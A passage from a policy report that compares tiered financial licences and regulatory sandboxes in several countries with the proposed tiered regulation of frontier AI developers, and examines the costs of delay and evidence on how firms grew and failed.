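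The objection is largely right about costs for frontier developers. A cost of 0.07 per cent is unlikely to change how fast a developer grows, though the developer may still postpone it for the small saving. The same bill could decide whether a start-up with a few million dollars enters the market.

Delay is different. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) gives a formula for the loss when something blocks a launch for a period Δ. If the firm is committed to launching, it loses

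*V*(1 − e^(−δΔ)) − *I*(1 − e^(−rΔ)),

where *V* is the value of the launch, *I* is the cost of launching, δ is the annual rate at which waiting uses up that value, and *r* is here an annual discount rate. The second part is a small consolation, since the firm also pays the launch cost later. If launching at once was the best choice, the formula gives an upper limit, because a firm that is free to cancel may use the wait to avoid a bad launch.

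Suppose, again with invented figures, that a launch is worth $1 billion and costs $200 million, δ is 20 per cent and *r* is 12 per cent. A one-month delay costs up to $14.5 million, about ten times The Future Society's estimate for all the compliance work on its largest model. Six months would cost up to $84 million. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* points out that AI tools can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as a hypothetical six-month buffer before developers may distribute a model's weights.

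Safety testing takes time even without a fixed waiting period. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluators with one to three weeks of access often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, while longer access may delay releases. The American state laws give a frontier developer only a weak reason to defer compliance because they don't make it wait for approval. A licence that delayed each release would give it a much stronger reason.

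Developers pay attention to their timing relative to rivals. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks have changed and say so publicly. But OpenAI has also accepted delay without a licensing law. In August 2026, TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cybersecurity capabilities.

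## What happened when fintech firms were given lighter licences?

Financial regulators have given lighter licences to new or small firms, some of which have since become very large while others have failed or lost their licences. Their histories give some idea of how big the growth benefit and the catch-up cost are in practice. But a lighter financial licence usually bans some profitable activity, such as lending, or comes with a growth cap, a regulator's limit on new customers, deposits or volume. The lower AI tiers in California's law and the FRONTIER Act do neither, so their closest financial parallels are the regimes with the loosest limits, in Brazil and Nigeria.

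| Regime | What the lighter licence allows | Main limit | What moves a firm up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, restricted licence | Banking on a trial scale | A$2 million of deposits in total | A two-year time limit |
| India, payments bank | Deposits and payments, no lending | ₹200,000 per customer at the end of each day | Nothing; some banks may apply to convert after five years |
| Nigeria, microfinance and mobile money | Deposits and small loans, or payments only | Area of operation; balance limits on accounts with little identification | Higher capital for a wider area |
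| Brazil, payment institution | Payment accounts and cards | No general cap on customers or volume | Capital rules that tighten with size and complexity |
| Singapore, standard payment institution | Payment services | S$3 million a month in one service, S$6 million across several | Exceeding a limit |
| UK, small e-money firm | Issuing electronic money | €5 million outstanding on average | Exceeding the limit |
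| UK, bank in mobilisation | Banking while it finishes its systems | £50,000 of deposits in total | A limit of about a year |
| Switzerland, fintech licence | Deposits, without lending them or paying interest | CHF 100 million | Exceeding the limit |
| US, state-regulated stablecoin issuer | Issuing dollar-backed digital tokens | $10 billion outstanding | Exceeding the limit, then 360 days |

### Australia's restricted banking licence

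The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, introduced a restricted licence in 2018 to increase competition in banking. A newcomer could do a small amount of banking while it built the systems and raised the capital for a full licence. According to APRA (2021), a restricted bank could hold no more than A$2 million of deposits in total, and the regulator did not expect the bank's balance sheet to grow much beyond A$100 million. The bank had two years to qualify for a full licence or leave banking.

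Volt received the first restricted licence in May 2018 and a full one in January 2019. Xinja, an app-based bank, received a restricted licence in December 2018, and APRA lifted the restrictions in September 2019. Both banks left the lighter tier within about nine months, and neither could have grown much there. A bank that lent out A$2 million of deposits at a margin of 3 per cent would earn A$60,000 a year, less than the salary of one compliance officer.

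Xinja grew after it moved up to a full licence. In January 2020 it launched a savings account paying 2.25 per cent interest, and within weeks it had taken in so much money that it stopped accepting new savers. It had no loans to earn the interest it owed them, and a large investment from Dubai never arrived. FST Media, which covers financial technology in Australia, attributes Xinja's demise to its lack of a product that produced income. Xinja announced in December 2020 that it would return all deposits, and APRA confirmed two months later that it had revoked Xinja's licence, according to FX News Group's *APRA extends IN1Bank's licence as restricted ADI*. Volt lasted until June 2022, when it failed to raise more capital and returned roughly A$100 million to about 6,000 customers.

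The lighter licence did not give these banks a head start. Xinja already held a full licence when it attracted customers with a high interest rate that its investors subsidised. The deposit cap constrained banks in the restricted stage and kept any failure there small, as APRA intended. But a bank under the cap could not test whether its business would make money at full size.

During APRA's review, one respondent asked for the A$2 million deposit cap to rise to A$5 million, and another complained that the cap was too small for a bank to test its market. APRA refused to raise it. It said the restricted stage was for proving that the bank was ready to open to the public, and that repaying depositors would be easier if they were few and had a personal connection to the bank. Restricted banks therefore offer deposits mainly to staff, relatives and friends. APRA also pointed out that a bank cannot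 pay its running costs out of deposits, so a higher cap would not have reduced its need for investors.

The final rules of August 2021 made the next tier stricter as well. A newly licensed bank must plan for its own closure, and APRA may limit its deposits until it shows it can control its growth. APRA calculates a new bank's minimum capital by three methods and applies the highest figure. One is the risk-based method it uses for established banks, but APRA expects to set a higher required ratio for new banks because they are riskier. The American AI tiers follow the opposite reasoning, with fewer duties for developers whose revenue is low.

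Of the first three restricted licensees, two moved up to full licences and later closed. The third, IN1Bank, needed more than two years, and APRA granted an extension because the pandemic and its own review had delayed the bank. Newcomers still kept applying. iTnews' *APRA is examining a dozen new applications from neobank hopefuls* (2021) quotes APRA's chairman, Wayne Byres, as saying the regulator had more than a dozen applications, some for restricted licences and some for full ones.

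### India's payments banks

India's lighter banking licence limits what a bank can do but not its total size. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, wanted to bring migrant workers, poor households and small businesses into the banking system. The RBI's *Guidelines for Licensing of "Payments Banks"* (2014) let a payments bank take deposits, issue debit cards and move money, but not lend. It had to put at least 75 per cent of its deposits into short-term government securities. It could hold at most ₹100,000 (then about $1,600) for each customer, but it could sign up any number of customers.

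The RBI applied the balance cap only at the end of the day, so a customer could move a much larger sum through an account during the day. In 2021, the RBI doubled the cap to ₹200,000, citing payments banks' progress in reaching new customers (*Enhancement of limit of maximum balance per customer*).

Neither figure mattered to most customers. Outlook Business' *Paytm Payments Bank Collapsed Like Many Others. Some Rivals Still Survive* (2026) reports that average balances typically range from ₹500 to ₹2,000, at most 1 per cent of the present cap. A bank that earns 6 per cent on a ₹2,000 balance makes ₹120 a year before paying interest to the customer. The ban on lending cost payments banks far more than the cap did. Outlook Business cites industry estimates that net interest margins are 2 to 3 per cent at payments banks and 7 to 9 per cent at India's small finance banks, which can lend. Payments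 over UPI, the national instant-payment network, bring in almost nothing because merchants pay no fee. Industry estimates suggest that payments banks' costs often exceed their income.

Many of the original entrants gave up. The RBI approved 11 applicants in 2015. BQ Prime's *Seven Years On, Payment Banks Survive On Thin Margins* reports that three surrendered their approvals within a year and two later became defunct, leaving six in operation. One of the two, Aditya Birla Idea Payments Bank, closed after 17 months. Business Insider India's *A 17-month old Indian Payments bank* (2019) reports that its part-owner said changes in the market had made the economic model "unviable". Most of the survivors rely on a larger parent, such as the mobile operator Airtel or the post office.

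Moving up to a fuller licence has been slow, and some payments banks cannot do it. In December 2025, more than eight years after it opened, Fino Payments Bank became the first to receive the RBI's approval in principle to become a small finance bank. The rules require control by Indian residents and five years of operation. Business Today's *Fino Payments Bank becomes first to secure RBI nod* (2025) notes that the payments banks owned by Airtel and Jio, another telecoms group, are not eligible. Fino said in March 2026 that its conversion was still within the RBI's 18-month timeline, although its chief executive had been arrested in a tax investigation, according to DealStreetAsia's *India's Fino Payments Bank says transition to small finance lender on track*. A firm gains little by growing first under a licence that earns it almost nothing and that it cannot upgrade.

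Paytm Payments Bank was among the largest of the group. Its associate company, One 97 Communications, runs the Paytm app and had built a popular digital wallet before the bank opened in 2017. Use of the wallet surged in late 2016, when the government abruptly withdrew most of the country's banknotes. The payments bank licence therefore can't explain Paytm's early growth, though it gave the company a bank that could run the wallet and offer savings accounts.

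The bank then broke the rules of its tier. In March 2022 the RBI ordered it to stop taking new customers. The RBI (2023) fined it ₹53.9 million, about $650,000. The bank had reported a cybersecurity incident late. It had also failed to identify the real owners of some businesses that used it to pay out money, had not monitored those payments, and had let some of the businesses' accounts exceed the balance cap. The cap therefore mattered for some business accounts, although it was irrelevant to an ordinary saver.

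RBI's *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A* (2024) was much harsher. After auditors found "persistent non-compliances", the RBI barred deposits and wallet top-ups from the end of February 2024, a date it later moved to mid-March. Customers could still withdraw their balances. The bank had continued to serve existing customers during the 22 months between the ban on new ones and this action.

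The RBI (2026) cancelled Paytm Payments Bank's licence on 24 April 2026, saying that the bank had acted against its depositors' interests and breached its licence conditions, but had enough cash to repay everyone. The bank was the first payments bank to lose its licence in this way, according to The Paypers' *RBI cancels Paytm Payments Bank licence* (2026), and its removal leaves five of the original 11. The Delhi High Court ordered the bank wound up in July (RBI, *Winding up of Paytm Payments Bank Limited*, 2026). The RBI announced in October that it had struck the bank off its official list of recognised banks (The Pioneer, *Paytm Payments Bank delisted by RBI*, 2026).

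The company behind the app fared much better. It moved its UPI payments to other banks in March 2024 and kept operating. On 13 November 2026 one of its subsidiaries received the RBI's approval in principle to issue wallets again. Business Standard's *Paytm wallet likely to see revival following RBI's in-principle nod* (2026) reports that One 97's shares reached ₹1,960 that day, more than six times their May 2024 low of ₹310 but below their 2021 IPO price of ₹2,150. Losing the wallet still did the company some permanent harm. Its chief financial officer told analysts that a wallet is less important now than it was three years ago because customers have switched to UPI.

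Paytm Payments Bank is better evidence about the penalty term in the deferral model than about firms profiting from light rules, because it faced strict rules and broke them. The RBI cancelled the bank's licence more than four years after its first serious restriction, and shareholders in the wider company recovered most of their losses in less time.

### Nigeria's microfinance and mobile-money licences

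Nigeria's lighter licences left far more room for growth. It has several sizes of microfinance licence, and the minimum capital rises with the area the bank serves, from ₦50 million for the smallest rural licence to ₦5 billion for a national one. A mobile-money operator may hold customers' balances and move their payments but may not lend. The central bank also limits how much each customer can hold, depending on how well the firm has identified them. A customer who has given only basic details may hold up to ₦300,000, a few hundred dollars, while a fully identified customer has no balance limit.

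OPay grew under a mobile-money licence. Moniepoint began in 2015 as TeamApt, which wrote software for banks. It then built a network of shopkeepers who handled cash and card payments for their neighbours, and obtained a microfinance licence in 2022. The geographical limits had little effect on either firm because the central bank had designed them for banks with branches, and a customer anywhere in the country could open an account by phone.

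Both companies benefited from light rules and a better product, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. Quick sign-up with little paperwork let them reach people whom ordinary banks ignored. But their biggest opportunity came in early 2023, when the central bank replaced the country's banknotes and cash ran short. Transfers through OPay and Moniepoint usually worked while those through the older banks often failed, and shopkeepers remembered which services had been reliable.

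In late April 2024 the central bank told OPay, Moniepoint and their rivals PalmPay and Kuda to stop opening accounts for new customers. Officials were worried about weak identity checks and about people using the accounts for illegal currency trading. The firms tightened their checks, and the halt ended in early June. The central bank also reportedly fined OPay and Moniepoint ₦1 billion (somewhat less than $1 million) each that year.

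The halt does not seem to have done lasting damage. In October 2024 Moniepoint raised $110 million at a valuation above $1 billion and said it was processing more than 800 million transactions a month. It kept growing under the stricter identity checks, so easy sign-up can't have been its only advantage.

Around the end of 2025 the central bank upgraded several of these firms, including Moniepoint and OPay, to national licences. A central bank official acknowledged that they were already operating nationwide in practice. The upgrade matched their licences to their existing operations, years after they had outgrown the old ones.

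Catching up was cheap for the fintech firms. At exchange rates of the time, the ₦5 billion of capital required for a national microfinance bank was worth about $3.4 million, roughly 3 per cent of what Moniepoint had raised in that single round. A commercial bank with a national licence needed 40 times as much, ₦200 billion, by March 2026. In terms of the deferral model, *K* was tiny compared with *G*, and the penalty was five weeks without new customers and a fine that either firm could easily afford. Of the cases here, Nigeria's comes nearest to the pattern that critics of AI tiers fear. But the upgraded firms had not reached the heaviest tier, and regulators could impose the identity rules that the firms eventually had to follow on a live service within weeks.

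### Brazil's payment institutions

A 2013 Brazilian law created payment institutions, which can issue cards and hold money in payment accounts without being banks. Nubank started the same year, and in 2014 it launched a credit card that had no annual fee and that customers managed from their phones. At the time, Brazil's five biggest banks controlled most of the country's lending and charged heavily for cards, so many Brazilians were ready to leave them. Nubank later added a separate finance company so that it could make loans.

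Payment institutions had to apply to Brazil's central bank for permission only when they passed a threshold, which for some services was R$500 million of payments over twelve months. Once a firm had permission, the rules put no general cap on its customers or volume. By the end of 2021, Nubank had about 54 million customers and had listed its shares in New York.

Nubank's main regulatory advantage was a lower capital requirement. A payment institution had to hold capital based on its payment volume or the balances it held, typically 2 per cent, while banks had to hold capital against the risk of everything they owned. If a payment institution owned a lender, the bank-style requirement applied only to the lender, not the whole group. The big banks complained for years that Nubank needed less capital than they did to do much the same business.

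In March 2022 the central bank agreed that the gap had become too wide. Its new rules sorted payment groups by type, and groups that combined payments with lending had to meet capital requirements for the whole group. The minimum capital requirement rose from 6.75 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2023 to 8.75 per cent in 2024 and 10.5 per cent in 2025, which brought these groups into line with banks. Smaller and simpler payment institutions kept lighter requirements.

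For a group with $10 billion of risk-weighted assets, the rise from 6.75 to 10.5 per cent means holding another $375 million of capital. The firm keeps that money, so if shareholders' money costs 10 percentage points more than borrowing, the extra capital costs $37.5 million a year. Nubank had raised about $2.6 billion from its share sale three months before the central bank announced the rules. While the requirements were rising, it made a profit of about $1 billion in 2023 and nearly $2 billion in 2024, by which time it had about 114 million customers.

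Nubank's profits doubled after the capital rules tightened, which suggests that its product mattered more to its success than the lighter rules did. But those rules may have helped most in the early years, when Nubank was losing money and could spend each dollar it didn't hold as capital on winning customers. Its later profits don't show how many of those customers it would have won under bank rules from the start.

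A second rule change shows that the lighter tier had given firms a financial advantage. Shops pay card issuers a fee each time a customer uses a card, and newer firms could earn more on prepaid cards than banks earned on debit cards. From April 2023 the central bank capped the fee at 0.7 per cent for prepaid cards and 0.5 per cent for debit cards. This reduced the advantage but still left prepaid issuers with a slightly higher fee.

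Brazil has since closed off most of the lightest tier. In September 2025, after criminals had used small payment firms to launder money and attack the payment system, the central bank stopped new payment institutions from opening without permission. It also moved the deadline for existing ones to apply from the end of 2029 to May 2026. In December 2025, soon after the authorities had restricted the word "bank" to firms with a banking licence, Nubank, which had been growing for twelve years, announced that it would seek one in Brazil during 2026.

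Nubank and Moniepoint are famous because they succeeded, so studying only firms like them would overstate the value of growing first. India's record helps correct for this because it includes all 11 approved applicants, most of which failed or stalled.

### Britain's small tiers and Revolut

Britain has a lighter tier for very small electronic-money firms, which hold customers' money for payments but can't lend it. A firm can register as small if its electronic money in circulation averages no more than €5 million. A firm that exceeds the limit has 30 days to apply for full authorisation, which has no size limit.

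A new bank can instead go through "mobilisation", a stage in which it holds a banking licence but may take only £50,000 in deposits while it finishes hiring staff and building systems. The stage normally lasts up to a year. The cap is too low for a bank to build a customer base during mobilisation. The new banks Monzo and Starling both completed the stage before they grew large.

Revolut, by contrast, grew large before it received a British banking licence. It launched in 2015 with a card that offered cheap foreign exchange and grew as an electronic-money business. It applied for the licence in early 2021 and received one with restrictions in July 2024. By then it had about nine million customers in Britain and more than 45 million worldwide, and had made a pre-tax profit of £438 million in 2023. The £50,000 cap applied only to its new British bank, so it didn't affect existing customers,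 who stayed with the electronic-money company. The bank was still in mobilisation when the usual twelve months ended in July 2025.

The electronic-money licence limited what Revolut could offer in Britain. It could not lend customers' balances, and those customers did not have the state-backed deposit insurance that a bank provides, which may be why many of them kept their salaries elsewhere. Revolut still became one of Europe's most valuable private companies. Its cheap currency exchange drew customers, and the lighter licence let it serve them without holding as much capital as a bank or being supervised like one. Revolut wanted a banking licence because lending was profitable, not because anything forced it to get one. An AI tier that only added duties would not attract developers in this way.

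### Smaller tiers in Singapore, Malaysia, Switzerland and the United States

Singapore divides payment firms by volume. A standard payment institution may process up to S$3 million a month in any one service, or S$6 million across several, and a firm that wants to exceed either figure must first obtain a major licence. Major institutions must protect customers' money in specified ways and lodge security with the regulator. A firm can still grow up to the limit before meeting these requirements, but unlike a developer under the FRONTIER Act, it needs permission before it grows further.

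Singapore sets higher capital requirements for new digital banks than for their established competitors, the opposite of a lighter licence. *How Can Licensing Regimes Keep Up with Financial Innovation in 2020?*, by the financial inclusion research group CGAP, reports that a new digital bank would need $1.1 billion, while an existing bank could set up a subsidiary to do similar business with $73 million. The requirement led at least one company to drop its bid. A new digital bank could start with $11 million if it accepted tight restrictions, then raise its capital as the regulator lifted them.

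Malaysia planned to set a lower minimum capital requirement for digital banks than for other banks, although both would be able to do largely the same things. CGAP warned that this could create room for regulatory arbitrage. Malaysia's final rules, published at the end of 2020, reduced that risk by capping a digital bank's assets at RM3 billion for its first three to five years. Singapore and Malaysia started from different positions but reached similar designs, with a low capital requirement at entry and a firm limit on size until the bank had proved itself. CGAP also warned that detailed tiers could push firms into particular business models, which fits what later happened to India's payments banks.

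Switzerland's fintech licence, available since 2019, lets a firm hold up to CHF 100 million of the public's money as long as it doesn't lend the money or pay interest on it. Only a handful of firms have taken it up. The government concluded that the licence was too restrictive to attract many businesses, and in October 2025 it proposed a replacement for payment firms without the CHF 100 million cap. The ban on using deposits probably deterred more firms than the cap, which few of them came near.

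Like the FRONTIER Act, the American GENIUS Act of July 2025 sets a size threshold and gives firms that cross it a fixed time to comply. It covers stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. An issuer with no more than $10 billion of tokens outstanding can choose state regulation over federal. If it passes $10 billion, it has 360 days to move under federal supervision. Otherwise it must stop issuing new tokens until it falls back below the threshold, unless a federal regulator grants a waiver. If an issuer decides to move and its tokens double every year, it will have nearly $20 billion outstanding when the 360 days end.

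The state tier may not be much lighter than the federal one. Davidson (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, explains that a federal committee must certify that a state's rules meet or exceed federal standards, and considers New York a likely candidate for certification because it already has strict rules for digital assets. If the committee applies that test seriously, an issuer would gain little from staying with a state except a familiar supervisor. The act takes full effect by January 2027, so issuers have not yet had a chance to test the line between the two tiers.

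### Does all-or-nothing licensing cause more arbitrage?

Huertas argues in *In-Principle Authorisation and Early-Activity Regimes* that demanding a full licence from the first day, as the histories of OPay and Nubank might suggest regulators should, would make arbitrage worse. The European Union already does this for much of finance. A firm can't do any regulated business until it is fully authorised, and then it may do everything its licence covers. While it waits, it can't test its systems on real business, and its investors' money sits idle.

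Huertas attributes the delays to supervisors' incentives. Everyone notices when a firm they approved fails, and careers suffer, but hardly anyone notices when they hold up a good firm for another year. It is therefore always safer for them to ask for one more document, and they delay instead of judging the risk. Meanwhile, the firm moves abroad or into an activity the rules don't cover, where the supervisor can't see it.

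To remedy this, Huertas proposes an "in-principle authorisation". A supervisor would grant it once a firm had sound management, enough capital, working controls against money laundering and a plan for an orderly closure. The firm could then carry out a fixed list of low-risk activities, such as testing its systems with real transactions or serving a few clients under a cap. It would have to meet agreed milestones within 12 months, with one possible extension of six months. If it broke the conditions, the supervisor could stop it at once. Huertas would also protect supervisors from personal liability for approvals made in good faith, since they would otherwise have little reason to use the new power.

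Huertas is a partner at PwC Legal, which advises companies applying for licences. The article relies on comparing legal systems and does not measure how many firms leave the EU because of delays, or whether staged entry brings them back. It also acknowledges that staged entry has gone wrong. Critics of British mobilisation called it a "shadow authorisation" with no decisive path to full operation or exit, and in the United States some firms went beyond the limits of the relief regulators had given them.

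Revolut's long wait gives the argument some support. For three and a half years British regulators put off deciding whether to let it operate as a bank, and it kept growing under an electronic-money licence, which involved less supervision. It could do this only because that licence set no limit on its size. If the licence had stopped at, say, one million customers, the delay would have held Revolut back and given it a strong reason to fix whatever was worrying the regulators.

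Australia's experience fits Huertas's proposal better than it first appears. Xinja and Volt both failed, but only after leaving the restricted stage, and their depositors lost nothing. The 2021 revision added much of what Huertas recommends, including clear milestones and a plan for closure.

Staged entry of this kind also differs from a light tier. Huertas wants supervisors to watch a firm most closely at the beginning, when it is small and easy to stop, and to let it expand as it proves itself. The American AI tiers instead add most of their duties only after a developer has grown.

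## Do regulatory sandboxes screen firms or mainly help them raise money?

A regulatory sandbox lets firms test products on real customers under supervision and relaxed rules. Like the lighter licences in Brazil and Nigeria, it gives a new firm an easier start, but a regulator chooses who gets in and the test lasts only a short time. If regulators choose well, a sandbox could help good firms enter the market and stop bad ones while they are small. If investors treat admission as official approval, it could instead help the chosen firms raise money to grow before anyone knows whether their products are safe.

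Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened the first sandbox in 2016. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions.

### From application to exit

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* set five conditions for applicants. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and offer customers a clear benefit. The firm must be ready to test, with a plan, enough money and a way to compensate customers if something goes wrong. It must also need the sandbox, so a large compliance department counts against it. A product that helps people get round their regulatory or tax obligations also counts against the firm.

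According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, officials take two to three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment, and a panel of senior staff then takes eight to twelve weeks to accept or reject it. Each accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it prepare the test. If the test involves regulated business, the firm must also apply for a restricted authorisation, which covers only what it has agreed with the FCA. An earlier version of the guidance allowed six to twelve months for this step. Testing normally lasts about six months. The firm then submits a final report, and it must apply again if it wants the FCA to lift the restrictions.

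On those timings, a firm that needs authorisation reaches the end of its test roughly 14 to 21 months after it first applies.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* explains that the regulator can waive or modify its own rules for a sandbox test, but not national or international law. The FCA can also promise in writing not to discipline a firm, but the promise ends with the test and does not limit what the firm owes its customers.

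A permanent lighter tier, such as the base tier of California's SB 53, admits every developer below the threshold and lets it stay there for years. The FCA instead chooses firms for its sandbox one by one and limits both the length of the test and the number of customers. A firm can't grow much during the test, so if the sandbox helps it grow first and comply later, the help must come from the money or reputation it gains by taking part.

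### Do sandbox firms do better?

The FCA reviewed its sandbox's first year favourably in its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). In the first two rounds, 146 firms applied, 50 were accepted and 41 tested a product. Three-quarters of the firms in the first round finished their tests. Of those, about 90 per cent were heading for a wider launch, and at least 40 per cent received investment during or after the test. But the FCA gave no figures for the 96 applicants it did not accept. If 40 per cent of them also found investors, the sandbox may have made no difference to funding.

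*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) makes a better comparison, between young firms already in the sandbox and those the FCA admitted later. The 56 firms entered in five rounds between 2016 and 2019. Because all of them were good enough to get in eventually, the comparison removes much of the effect of selection. In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1 per cent chance of raising money, and entry added 3.1 percentage points. The amount raised went up by about 15 per cent, or $700,000 at the average deal size. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded within about two years. A second comparison, between 54 sandbox firms and 158 similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

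The 15 per cent figure is rough. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues used the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether the amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The change in the chance of raising money does not depend on the units.

Small and young firms gained the most from entering the sandbox. More of their money came from first-time and foreign investors, who probably knew least about them, which suggests that investors took admission as a sign of quality. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, so the case officers' advice probably helped too. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and obtained more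 patents. But a firm with more money tends to last longer whether or not its product is good for customers.

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) tried to separate two explanations for the success of sandbox firms: screening (better firms apply or the FCA picks them) and momentum (firms improve because they took part). They paired sandbox firms with high-growth start-ups of the same age and industry, using 46 pairs to compare company size and 38 to compare fundraising. Sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, against 11 in the comparison group, and raised money in 17 per cent of quarters, against 13 per cent. These gaps did not widen significantly after firms entered the sandbox, which points to screening.

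The second study is too small to contradict the first on whether entry helps a firm raise money. It estimated that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The 3.1-point rise Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range.

Sandbox firms were probably stronger to begin with, and admission probably also helped them raise money sooner. Neither study shows how much of the screening was done by the FCA, because strong firms may have been more likely to apply. Comparing firms that the FCA narrowly accepted with firms it narrowly rejected would help to settle this, and the FCA should have the records to do it.

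Hellmann and colleagues also looked for effects on firms outside the sandbox. For each additional firm that entered, the number of new high-growth start-ups in its industry was roughly 9 per cent higher two quarters later. The number raising money was about 4 per cent higher after a year. Most of the other quarters they tested showed no clear change, so chance may explain part of these increases. If the effect is real, it weakens an objection that Knight and Mitchell's *The Sandbox Paradox* raises, that a sandbox may give its members an unfair advantage over their competitors. Rivals may learn from a test what the regulator will accept, and copy it.

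The World Bank review covers many more countries and collects case studies and lessons that are useful to an official designing a sandbox. But it can't show that sandboxes caused more innovation, because governments that open them may already have been keen to attract financial technology firms.

Sandboxes can also be expensive. The CGAP-World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which received 31 responses from the 62 regulators it approached, found that running one may cost over $1 million. Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) cites a United Nations-backed report in which almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. The report also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without testing on live customers.

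### Riskwashing

None of these evaluations measured harm to customers, the main concern of the sandbox's critics. Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the FCA of "riskwashing", a term modelled on greenwashing. A regulator riskwashes a product when it makes the product seem less risky through a superficial or narrow imitation of a risk assessment.

They give three reasons why a sandbox does this. A test on a small, carefully selected group of customers can't show what would happen if millions of people used the product. The regulator and the firm talk in private, so outsiders learn only what the two choose to publish. And the FCA is no longer an independent judge of the product, because its case officer has helped shape it.

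The first reason is hard to dispute, because some dangers, such as thousands of automated advisers all telling their clients to sell at once, appear only at scale. The funding studies also give the argument some support, since investors seem to treat admission as a mark of quality. The FCA is aware of the problem, and its guidance discourages applications that seek endorsement. But Brown and Piroska show how riskwashing could happen without establishing how often it does. They worked mainly from the FCA's own documents, after its sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions, and they do not identify a firm whose sandbox test misled customers about a risk that later hurt them.

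Defenders of sandboxes reply that supervisors would know even less without them. The FCA describes several tests in which its early involvement helped it learn something or prevent harm. Firms offering automated financial advice had to have a qualified adviser check the output, in one case before customers could act on it. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend the customer most of its value interest-free, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case it could not. Officials also saw firsthand that banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of new firms, which prevented some of them from testing as planned.

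Allen doubts that regulators need a sandbox to learn such things. Only volunteers take part, so supervisors learn nothing about firms that already comply with the law or firms that claim it doesn't apply to them. A regulator that has chosen and helped a firm may also come to want it to succeed and be reluctant to share bad news about it with other authorities. Many financial regulators already have advice offices, where officials can learn about new products without relaxing any rules.

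Allen is right that advice doesn't require a waiver, but a regulator can't learn how customers respond to a product just by discussing it with the firm. The British regulator gets much of that information from its sandbox while relaxing the rules only slightly, because the tool it used most in the first year was the restricted authorisation. Allen's objection is stronger against sandboxes that suspend laws, as several of the newer AI programmes do. The article's doubts about the usefulness of generative AI have dated quickly, but its points about volunteers and favouritism don't depend on them.

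### After firms leave

No published study appears to have tracked how many of a sandbox's graduates later broke the rules, mistreated customers or lost their licences. This is the most important gap in the evidence. A regulator could fill it by checking its enforcement records for past participants and comparing them with similar firms that never took part.

*Sandbox Fictions* (Sarro, 2025), a study of how Canadian securities regulators handled cryptocurrency trading platforms, comes closest. The regulators reduced the worst danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose customers' assets, as happened at the Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX. But they tended to act on other risks only if these resembled familiar risks from traditional finance, or after customers had suffered enough harm to attract public attention.

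Regulators still supervised the Canadian platforms through individual waivers long after the platforms had formally left the sandbox, and 19 were operating this way when Sarro wrote. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without a public explanation. In 2023 and 2024, regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins that the terms, according to the regulators' own public statements, did not allow. A firm in that position can keep growing under special terms well after the test is over, so a temporary sandbox can become a lighter tier that no legislature created.

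Unlike the financial sandboxes, Utah's sandbox for legal services provides regular public data on complaints. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court began to let companies owned by non-lawyers, and services that relied on non-lawyers or software, give legal help under supervision. Participants had to report their services and complaints to a court office, which looked for three harms: a customer getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use a legal right, or buying a service they didn't need. The office's reports showed roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services.

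That rate is reassuring but probably an underestimate, since someone who loses a claim because of bad advice may never find out that the advice was bad. There was also no matching figure for ordinary law firms.

The court planned a two-year pilot, then extended it to seven years. In 2024 it narrowed the programme by requiring participants to show that they would reach people in Utah whom the existing market served poorly. Participation fell from several dozen companies to about a dozen. The complaint figures gave the court little reason to tighten the rules, but it had created the sandbox to widen access to legal help, and a company could satisfy its customers without doing that. The case shows that a regulator can tighten a sandbox after companies have built businesses in it, at least while those businesses are small.

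### AI sandboxes in late 2026

A firm has no reason to enter a sandbox unless a rule restricts what it wants to do. Sarro makes this point about the Canadian platforms, which applied because securities law broadly prohibited what they did. Most American AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so a sandbox offers them little. Sandboxes are more attractive to companies that use AI in work the law already restricts, such as medicine.

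| Programme | What it relaxes | Time limit | Size limit | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, FCA sandbox | Some FCA rules; restricted authorisation for the test | About 6 months | Small number of customers, set in the test plan | Firm applies to lift its restrictions |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | Fines under the Act | Set for each project, can be extended | No general limit | Exit report; ordinary duties apply |
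| Utah, AI programme | Penalties and rules named in an agreement | 12 months, plus one extension of 12 | Number and type of users, set in the agreement | Ordinary law applies |
| Texas, AI programme | State licensing and other rules, but not the state's core AI prohibitions | 36 months, can be extended | No general limit | Ordinary law applies |
| US, SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Federal regulations | 2 years, renewable four times | No general limit | Rules return unless the government changes them |
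| UK, AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Selected regulations | Temporary, length to be set | To be set | Successful changes could become permanent |

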